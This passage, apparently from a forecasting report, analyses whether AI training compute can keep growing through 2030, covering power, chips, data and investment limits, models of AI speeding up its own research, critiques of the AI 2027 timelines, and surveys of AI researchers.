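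The same comparison can give different rates of improvement, depending on whether it counts tokens or money. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). At a yearly rate, the number of tokens needed fell 25-fold, but the cost fell only about fivefold because each token was more expensive.

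The low end is the safer choice for projecting the best models of 2030 because it measures the quantity that the formula needs. But multiplying the rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress assumes that they are independent. Epoch AI cites evidence that researchers need growing compute to find better algorithms. If so, a shortage of chips would slow both.

### Three forecasts on one scale

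Forecasts often express 2030 training compute as a multiple of a baseline, but they use different baselines. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any run in Epoch AI's list of key findings.

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The Decoder reported this as a 10,000-fold increase over GPT-4. The 2025 report extends the trend to 10²⁹ FLOP, which it describes as 1,000 times the largest models at the time. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, gives 125-fold growth, which is the current rate of fivefold a year for three years. The table measures this growth from Grok 4.

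| Forecast | Baseline | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-4 | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 10,000 | 400 |
| On-trend run in *AI in 2030* | Largest models of 2025 | 10²⁹ FLOP | 5,000 | 200 |
| 125-fold | Grok 4, for comparison | 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 3,100 | 125 |
| Fivefold a year to January 2030 | Grok 4 | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 35,000 | 1,400 |

The headline multiples differ by a factor of 80, but the amounts of compute in the first three rows differ only by about three. (The 1,000-fold figure doesn't quite fit its own endpoint. It would need a largest model of 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used five times that.)

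The last row matters more. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, they will pass 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the spring of 2029 and reach 3.5 × 10³⁰ at the end of 2030. It is therefore much easier to answer whether the inputs can support a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run than whether they can sustain the trend through 2030.

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated an upper limit for each physical input. It counted chips in equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that was standard at the time.

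| Constraint | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the computation | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

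The last of the five constraints exists because some steps of training have to wait for others. It is the loosest, and nothing planned for this decade comes near it.

### Power

Epoch based its estimate of power demand on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip needs about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler number formats to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

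To estimate supply, the analysis started from the roughly 40 gigawatts of capacity in US data centres. Growth of 15% a year would take this to 90 gigawatts by 2030, of which uses other than AI would need 60. If the best-supplied company got a third of the rest and gave 80% of its share to a single run, it would have about 8 gigawatts for that run. That is enough, though with little to spare, and the central estimate depends on the difference between total capacity and non-AI demand, both of which are large and uncertain. The 2025 report used a simpler method, extending the 2.1-fold annual growth in power per run, and arrived at about 10 gigawatts.

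In November 2026 the largest AI data centre is an Amazon site in New Carlisle that Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts for the computers alone. Epoch expects about 80% of such estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure. Epoch also reports that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

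The construction schedule suggests slower growth. The largest site on it, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, is due to reach 2,263 megawatts in May 2028, which implies that the size of the largest site will double in nearly 17 months. Epoch does not track every site, but a larger one opening by then would probably be under construction already, because a site of this size takes about two years to build. A single campus would reach 6 gigawatts in late 2028 if the largest size doubled every ten months, but not until the spring of 2030 at the schedule's pace.

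Developers can get around this by spreading a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra. The distance between sites is a fairly small obstacle. Epoch calculates that synchronising data centres across the whole United States takes 110 milliseconds, which still allows 240 million updates to the model in 300 days. The five largest planned sites add up to 9.1 gigawatts by 2028, but they serve competing companies, so no single company could use them all.

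A 6-gigawatt run by 2030 therefore looks achievable for one or two companies, but continuing the full fivefold trend does not. With the same efficiency assumptions, a run of 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP at the end of 2030 would need around 100 gigawatts, more than twice the top of Epoch's range. New transmission lines take about ten years, and new power plants have recently waited about five years for a grid connection, so much of what the grid can deliver in 2030 is already settled. But gas and solar plants beside the data centre take under two years. Epoch estimated that power would add about 40% to the cost of the chips by 2030, which companies could afford.

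### Chips

The 2024 analysis expected the production of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year. This range depended on the supply of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does this packaging for Nvidia. Epoch assumed that a single company would own 10 to 40% of the world's AI chips and use about 80% of them for training. Its median estimate was that 100 million H100 equivalents would be available for one training run, five times as many as a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP requires.

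Supply since then has been strong. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100 equivalents. Broadcom's shipments of Google-designed chips alone added another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. If the stock also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will rise from 15 million to 100 million H100 equivalents in a little over two years. A company with a fifth of that stock could then run 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

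But training runs have been growing faster than the stock of chips, and this can't go on indefinitely. The 2025 report estimated that a leading run occupied about 2.5% of all installed AI chips. If runs grow fivefold a year and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year, and by 2030 one run would occupy 80% of the world's AI chips. With the report's lower rates, 4-fold for runs and 2.3-fold for chips, the share would still be about 40%. Longer runs would ease the problem, but the report finds that leading runs have settled at about two months, partly because a later run with better methods might overtake a long one. On these figures, training runs will have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the chip supply around 2029, even if every factory expands on schedule.

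Memory may be a further constraint. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. The increase could reflect scarcity or more memory per chip.

### Data

Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the supply of text limits how much compute a training run can use. Training compute, C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, becomes C ≈ 0.3 × tokens². The largest known training sets in 2024 held about 15 trillion tokens, and Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion after duplicates are removed. Training on all 500 trillion would take roughly 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly less than the run that the 2025 report projects.

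Training sets have grown 2.7-fold a year. If they keep growing at that rate from 15 trillion tokens in 2024, they would use up the whole web around the beginning of 2028. According to the 2025 report, developers could exhaust public text even before 2027, particularly if they train small models on more data than recommended under the Chinchilla rule.

Images, video and audio could increase the stock of training data several times. The compute that training can use well grows with the square of the amount of data, so three times as many tokens would support nine times the compute. This assumes that a token of video improves a model as much as a token of text, which nobody has shown. In 2025, models were still worse at answering questions about images than at answering harder questions in plain text.

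Synthetic data, which models generate themselves, is the more important way around a shortage of training data. It works best where a computer can check the answer, for example by running tests on a program. The Chinese developer DeepSeek is thought to have turned tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems into trillions of tokens of training material for its R1 model. It is unclear whether a model can teach itself things outside what it has already learned, and Epoch AI cites early evidence that this may be a limit. Data is probably the constraint that outsiders can estimate least well. The upper end of the 2024 range is more than 3,000 times the lower end, compared with 50 times for chips.

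### Money

No physical quantity limits investment, so Epoch asked what the trend would cost and whether anyone would have reason to pay. It based its cost estimate on *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of more than 500 systems. Epoch's extrapolation is that the leading machine in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, use 9 gigawatts of power and cost $200 billion, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. That price may be too low, because Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts. At that rate, 9 gigawatts would cost nearly $290 billion.

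Epoch argued in 2025 that the spending could pay for itself. The revenue of leading AI companies was roughly tripling each year, and if that continued, it would reach hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. If AI doubled output on half of all tasks that people can do remotely, GDP might rise by 7 to 10%. But investors have to commit the money years before they know whether it will pay off.

Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June, Epoch projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, further growth in spending would depend on borrowing, new investors or rapidly rising revenue. Epoch's August case study of Anthropic still concluded that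 financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion, and Epoch AI finds this spending growing fourfold a year. At that pace, Anthropic alone would be spending about $640 billion a year after two more years and $2.6 trillion after three, so the growth rate will almost certainly fall before 2030. Better chips would offset only part of that slowdown, since a dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year. If spending doubled each year instead, the computing power it buys would grow about threefold a year.

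### Whether reasoning has used up its cheap gains

Constraints on supply matter less if extra compute stops improving models much. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord argued that this point was close. Since 2024, developers have relied on two newer uses of compute: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and longer inference, in which the finished model writes out more reasoning before it replies.

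Ord compared the gains from inference and reinforcement learning using charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. A curve for the later o3 model looked much the same.

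Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first despite these poor returns, because it began as perhaps 1% of the training cost. A tenfold increase then raised the total by less than a tenth. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as the original training, as xAI suggested was already true of Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected room for another 10-fold or 100-fold increase beyond GPT-5, after which the inexpensive gains would end. He gives no year, but if training compute grows fivefold a year and all the growth goes to reinforcement learning, developers would use up that room roughly between the end of 2026 and the spring of 2028.

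That would leave longer inference, but a company has to pay for 30 times more reasoning every time somebody uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once.

In its February 2026 reply, Epoch AI accepted that reinforcement learning helps largely by making long answers useful, but disputed how long the high cost of those answers would last. The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, so at the fastest rate a task that costs $50,000 when it first becomes possible costs $500 two years later. Epoch also considered the 10,000-fold figure fragile, because it comes from a few points on charts after OpenAI had removed the numbers from their axes. Ord did find a version with relative numbers, which partly answers this objection. Better methods can also change how much models improve with added compute. In one set of small experiments, a newer training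 algorithm gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older one. Epoch admits that the fall in cost may look faster on benchmarks than in real work, because small models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle.

The reply is convincing about how soon a new capability becomes affordable, but less so about when the next one will arrive. If each year's hardest tasks need ten times as much inference as the previous year's, a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost only keeps the newest capability at about the same price.

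Evidence from 2026 shows that the burden is real and that companies have been able to carry it. Epoch found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. *Don't get used to cheap AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic's margin rose from −94% in 2024 to about +40% in 2025, even though inference cost more than it had expected. OpenAI, however, was on course to burn $14 billion in 2026. Progress in capability has not slowed so far. The Epoch Capabilities Index still rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this kind of reasoning. If Ord is right and the pace falls back to 6 from the start of 2028, the index would still rise, but it would end 2030 about 24 points below its present trend, which is a large shortfall.

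### What would have to fail, and by when

A fall in enthusiasm alone would not stop inputs from growing before 2030. Even if chip sales stayed flat from tomorrow, each quarter's purchases would add to the world's stock of chips. That stock would stop growing only if buyers cut their purchases to the level needed to replace old chips.

Investors would also have to pull back early. Because a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, much of what will open in 2028 is already under construction. For capacity to stop growing during 2029, companies would have to start no new sites after about the end of 2027, or abandon half-finished ones. A power shortage would have to follow a similar schedule, leaving the sites due in 2027 and 2028 finished but unconnected, and on-site gas and solar would have to fail to fill the gap. Chip supply could fall faster, because so much of it passes through TSMC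 that a war or disaster in Taiwan could cut it within months.

Companies that ran out of training text could move compute to inference, so a text shortage alone would not stop growth. It would matter most if combined with other failures. Around 2028, developers may have used up both the web's text and the low-cost gains from reinforcement learning, just as the largest builders depend on outside money. If synthetic data also disappointed, investors would have good reason to leave. This seems the most plausible way for ordinary market forces to end the build-out before 2030 without new regulation.

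A mere slowdown is far more likely, and it would change less than one might expect. If the largest training runs grew threefold instead of fivefold a year from Grok 4 onwards, they would still reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the end of 2030.

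## Models of AI speeding up AI research

The projections above assume that algorithms keep improving about threefold a year, however capable the models become. But AI systems now do part of the research that produces those improvements. If better models help people find better algorithms, and those algorithms produce better models, progress may accelerate. Forecasts for 2030 depend heavily on the strength of this effect, called AI research feedback.

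Many writers call AI speeding up AI research "recursive self-improvement", a confusing term. According to METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), some people use it for any feedback at all, some only for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and some for a process that no longer needs people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it in the last sense, for systems that can fully build their own successors. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term. They ask whether progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Even full automation of research doesn't guarantee this acceleration, because new ideas could get harder to find faster than the automated researchers improve.

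### The growth equation

The standard equation comes from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the total research effort:

rate of improvement in A = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here k is a constant, λ is how strongly extra effort raises the rate of discovery, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

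g = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

If β is positive and effort stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. Industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing ever more research to keep growth steady.

Feedback makes effort depend on A. Suppose that R = X × A^m, where X stands for the inputs from outside the loop, such as people and chips. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency then multiplies research effort by 2^m, because the better models do more of the work or do it better. If X is fixed, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λm − β), so growth speeds up when λm is greater than β. Dividing by β gives the condition

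S = (λ/β) × m > 1

S is the strength of the loop. If S is exactly 1, growth stays exponential, and if S is below 1, growth fades.

Suppose λ and β are both 0.5 and the first doubling of A takes eight months, which is close to the recent pace. If m is 0.6, S is also 0.6, and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. The tenth takes 28 months, and all ten take more than 13 years. If m is 1.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The tenth takes just over two months, and all ten take less than four years. In this second case, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within 62 months. Real systems would reach some limit first, so nobody should take the equation literally near that date.

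A loop weaker than 1 can still matter a great deal as long as people and chips keep growing in number. Growth then settles at a steady rate:

g = (λ/β) × (growth rate of X) / (1 − S)

At a feedback strength of 0.6, algorithmic progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without feedback. AI could therefore more than double the pace of progress without any self-sustaining acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar distinction using a "reproduction number", which is above 1 when each improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles and below 1 when it leads to smaller ones. In the paper's simplest model, more productive research speeds up progress but does not change whether the number is above or below 1. The number also need not cross 1 at any particular level of capability, and a period of self-amplification can later end as further improvements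 become harder.

### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues use public data to make a rough estimate of how much better AI must raise research productivity for the loop to sustain itself. They put the return to research, λ/β, at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 6.5 points when efficiency grows 2.7-fold. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet this threshold.

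They estimate the actual gain at around 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. That gives a loop strength of about 0.6, which is below the threshold, so the loop would fade.

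The fourfold figure is very likely too high. If the true gain is twofold, the strength is only about 0.3. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and each extra point probably helps more now than it did in early 2025.

The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of tenfold algorithmic progress a year. At that rate, the return to research roughly doubles, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% gain is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

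The paper also describes a way to use spending to estimate the gain. If companies divide their budgets sensibly, the gain per index point is the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor that older studies put between 0.15 and 0.3. A gain of 15% per point would require companies to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers. There are no public data on the actual share, but in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model, so the share was probably small then. Even the 9% estimate would imply a share of roughly 30 to 60%, which suggests that the engineers overestimate their speed-up, that the older factor is out of date, or both. METR calls the whole calibration very loose and a first draft.

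### When experiments set the pace

Researchers usually have to test a new algorithm by training models with it, and this takes chips. A company that could run a million AI researchers might still have compute for only a few large experiments at a time. How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. Economists often describe such trade-offs with the formula

R = [a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

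L is labour, whether human or AI, and E is compute for experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is high when labour and compute can easily replace each other. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, with *a* set to 0.5.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
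| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 270 times | none |

With an elasticity below 1, the loop weakens as AI labour becomes abundant, and a loop that starts above the threshold can drop below it. Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the relative prices of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even a good estimate from past data would be an unreliable guide to full automation, when labour might grow a thousandfold while compute barely changed.

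Fixed training compute could also limit the gains. The same paper cites evidence that algorithmic efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some new algorithms may therefore help only when developers also increase training compute. If so, automated researchers would run out of useful discoveries until more chips arrived. But companies may have found such algorithms because they were scaling up and had reason to look for them.

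AI may also speed up only part of the work. If the programs that run calculations on a chip already reach 50% of its maximum efficiency, perfecting them can at most double their speed. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because many people suspect that agents take only the low-hanging fruit.

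METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the March 2026 record. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The test is hard because the easy gains are already gone, but developers at the frontier face the same difficulty.

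### The curve behind AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, came with a forecast of when companies would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could match a company's best programmers while working much faster and running as many copies. One of its two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about a 40% probability each to steady exponential growth and to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. They then shortened the resulting timeline to account for AI speeding up research.

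*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, objected most strongly to the accelerating curve. The first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months (4.5/0.1) from any starting point. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, which take 37 months on the accelerating curve. Starting from 15 billionths of a second would add 36 doublings but only eight months. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, those extra doublings would take more than 13 years.

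A Reddit user put the same absurd starting value into the group's simulation. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035, so the starting horizon did matter in simulations that used the exponential curve. titotal also pointed out that the forecasters treated both the 10% and the initial horizon as exactly known.

The case for the 10% figure was weak. The forecasters guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks, because the longest tasks need few additional skills. titotal doubted this, partly because models have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. The forecasters also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. A better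 argument is that the trend must bend upward if AI ever outperforms people at tasks of every length, though we can't infer from this when the bend will come or how sharp it will be.

In its *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project admits to "important limitations and a few outright errors". Correcting the problems found by titotal and another critic moved the median for a superhuman coder, with Lifland's parameters, from August 2027 to November 2029. According to the LessWrong copy of the reply, the group still rejected most of the criticisms and argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of building models, but it does not justify confidence in this one, because the corrections moved its median by more than two years, almost the whole span of the original forecast.

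### The AI Futures Project's later model

AI Futures Project replaced the method in December 2025. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the superhuman coder in December 2031 with Lifland's median parameters, compared with January 2027 for the accelerating curve in the old model. About two years of the difference come from a weaker effect of AI on research before that milestone. The old model left out diminishing returns, which amounts to setting β to zero in the growth equation, so any feedback made growth accelerate. Another year comes from including compute for experiments, and the rest from slower growth in inputs and other parameter changes.

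The new model first simulates the automation of coding. Its main inputs are a leading company's compute, its human workforce and METR's time horizons. The model extends the horizon trend using effective compute rather than calendar time, so slower growth in chips delays progress and AI help with research speeds it up. This stage ends with an automated coder, a system so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

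In the next stage, AI automates "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI has the taste of the best human researcher and can do all the research without people. Later milestones include a system at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which the group defines as outperforming the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional.

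Faster coding matters less in these later stages because a shortage of compute for experiments limits the work. Whether the loop sustains itself then depends mainly on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median values, taste doesn't improve fast enough, and if it were the only thing improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last. But the doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, which draw the uncertain parameters at random from ranges that Lifland chose. Only some of the values rest on data, and the group calls the others "intuitive guesses".

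The same simulations give a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. He allows for AI that also speeds up hardware research and production, and for companies moving to research that needs fewer experiments.

Three months later, in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now believed that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, that cut alone moves the date about six months earlier.

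In its August update, the AI Futures Project added two alternatives to the time horizon, because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. The other extrapolates uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. A simple version uses Kokotajlo's medians: the current uplift is 2, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, and uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. If the current uplift is instead 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030.

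The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo finds somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak evidence because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They admit they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift values. The update also made very fast takeoffs less likely, because companies in the model must now train a new system before it can benefit from better algorithms. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

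### What developers have measured

Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They suggest that planners revise their longer timelines if AI automates more than half of that research. It is hard to know when AI has reached that point.

Cunningham and colleagues collect most of the figures in the table below. The share of code comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*, and the spending figures come from an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) described. The staff estimate for 2025 and the METR study appear in the AI Futures Project's August update.

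| Measure | Result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's code written by Claude | Under 5% before Claude Code, 80% in 2026 | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Speed-up from using Claude | 1.25-fold in September 2025, 4-fold in April 2026 | Anthropic's own staff |
| AI research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 50% for 2025 models, 64% for Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic |
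| Median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on agents | Near zero in February 2026, about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Speed-up from using AI, in a survey of technical workers | 1.4-fold to 2-fold | The workers, to METR |
| Speed-up from using AI, in a study | 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold | METR |

Companies that sell these systems reported the figures in the first five rows themselves, and the survey also relies on people's impressions of their own work. Anthropic's two staff estimates aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one covered only about 30 of the heaviest users of Claude Code. METR thinks its study's result is too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

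None of these figures measures how fast research is advancing. Engineers can merge eight times as much code because writing it now takes so little effort that they write things they would once have skipped. Higher spending may mean that agents do more work or that they run on a more expensive model. Willison guesses that the late-summer jump came when staff gained access to what became GPT-6 Astra. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing else changes, even a real fourfold speed-up in coding means a project gets done only 1.6 times as fast.

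Direct tests of research skill give mixed results. Developers report in their system cards that models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, cited by the AI Futures Project, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. According to OpenAI's figures, discussed above, its agents still failed at more than half of two- to four-hour research tasks in October 2026.

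The best outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's finding, described above, that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025. This doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining, because a loop with a strength of 0.6 could eventually speed up algorithmic progress 2.5-fold, and Anthropic's spending on compute has also been growing fourfold a year. The evidence would be stronger if the pace kept rising while compute and staff grew at a steady rate, but a year of data from one company is too little to show that.

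### Why small differences lead to very different forecasts

Because feedback compounds, forecasters who agree about today's systems can disagree widely about those of 2030. The table extends the earlier example from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030. It keeps λ and β at 0.5, starts with a doubling time of eight months and holds people and compute fixed. The last column converts the gain to index points, at 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold improvement.

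| Loop strength (S) | Each doubling compared with the last | Gain in algorithmic efficiency by the end of 2030 | Gain on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% longer | 12-fold | 16 points |
| 0.6 | 15% longer | 24-fold | 21 points |
| 1 | the same | 64-fold | 27 points |
| 1.4 | 13% shorter | 1,800-fold | 49 points |
| 2 | 29% shorter | no finite answer after April 2029 | no finite answer |

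The published inputs give a loop strength from about 0.3, with a twofold speed-up for engineers, to 1.2, with a fourfold speed-up and tenfold algorithmic progress, a range that covers both sides of the threshold. Raising the strength from 0.6 to 1.4 adds 28 index points by the end of 2030, or two years of progress at the recent rate. That would change which tasks AI can do, but it is far from an explosion. Forecasts of superintelligence before 2030 generally require a loop strength well above 1, or a threshold that today's systems are already close to.

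The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially for reasons other than AI doing research. The AI Futures Project's model has a separate parameter for whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) warns that this parameter alone could move the date of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's December settings, switching to exponential growth delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. Feedback magnifies such differences, because an automated coder would have two years to speed up research before 2030 if it arrived in 2028, but none if it arrived in 2034.

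A loop above 1 would not necessarily speed up everything else. AI might improve fastest at work that computers can check, such as making training code more efficient, without getting much better at judgement or at messy jobs outside software. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow system might discover a learning method that broadened progress. Developers could reduce some of the uncertainty by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI agents. Outsiders now have almost no data on spending on agents.

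## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and their record

A few forecasters chose most of the numbers in the models of AI research feedback. Surveys and tournaments collect forecasts from far more people and let each person choose a method. They also build a track record, because some of their questions are about events only a year or two ahead, and the outcomes of several are now known.

### Surveys of AI researchers

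*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* draws on the longest-running survey of AI researchers, conducted by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 the project has asked people who publish at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, defines this as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Of the 1,634 researchers invited to take part in the first survey, 352 replied. On average they gave a 10% chance of reaching that point within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45.

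The newest edition of the survey came out in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, when the best model's 50% time horizon was about 40 minutes. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The team thinks staff of the leading AI companies, who see the newest systems first, are probably under-represented because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

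The survey also asks when every occupation will be automatable, a milestone it calls "full automation of labor". The table shows when the combined forecast for each milestone reaches 50% probability.

| Year of survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
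| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
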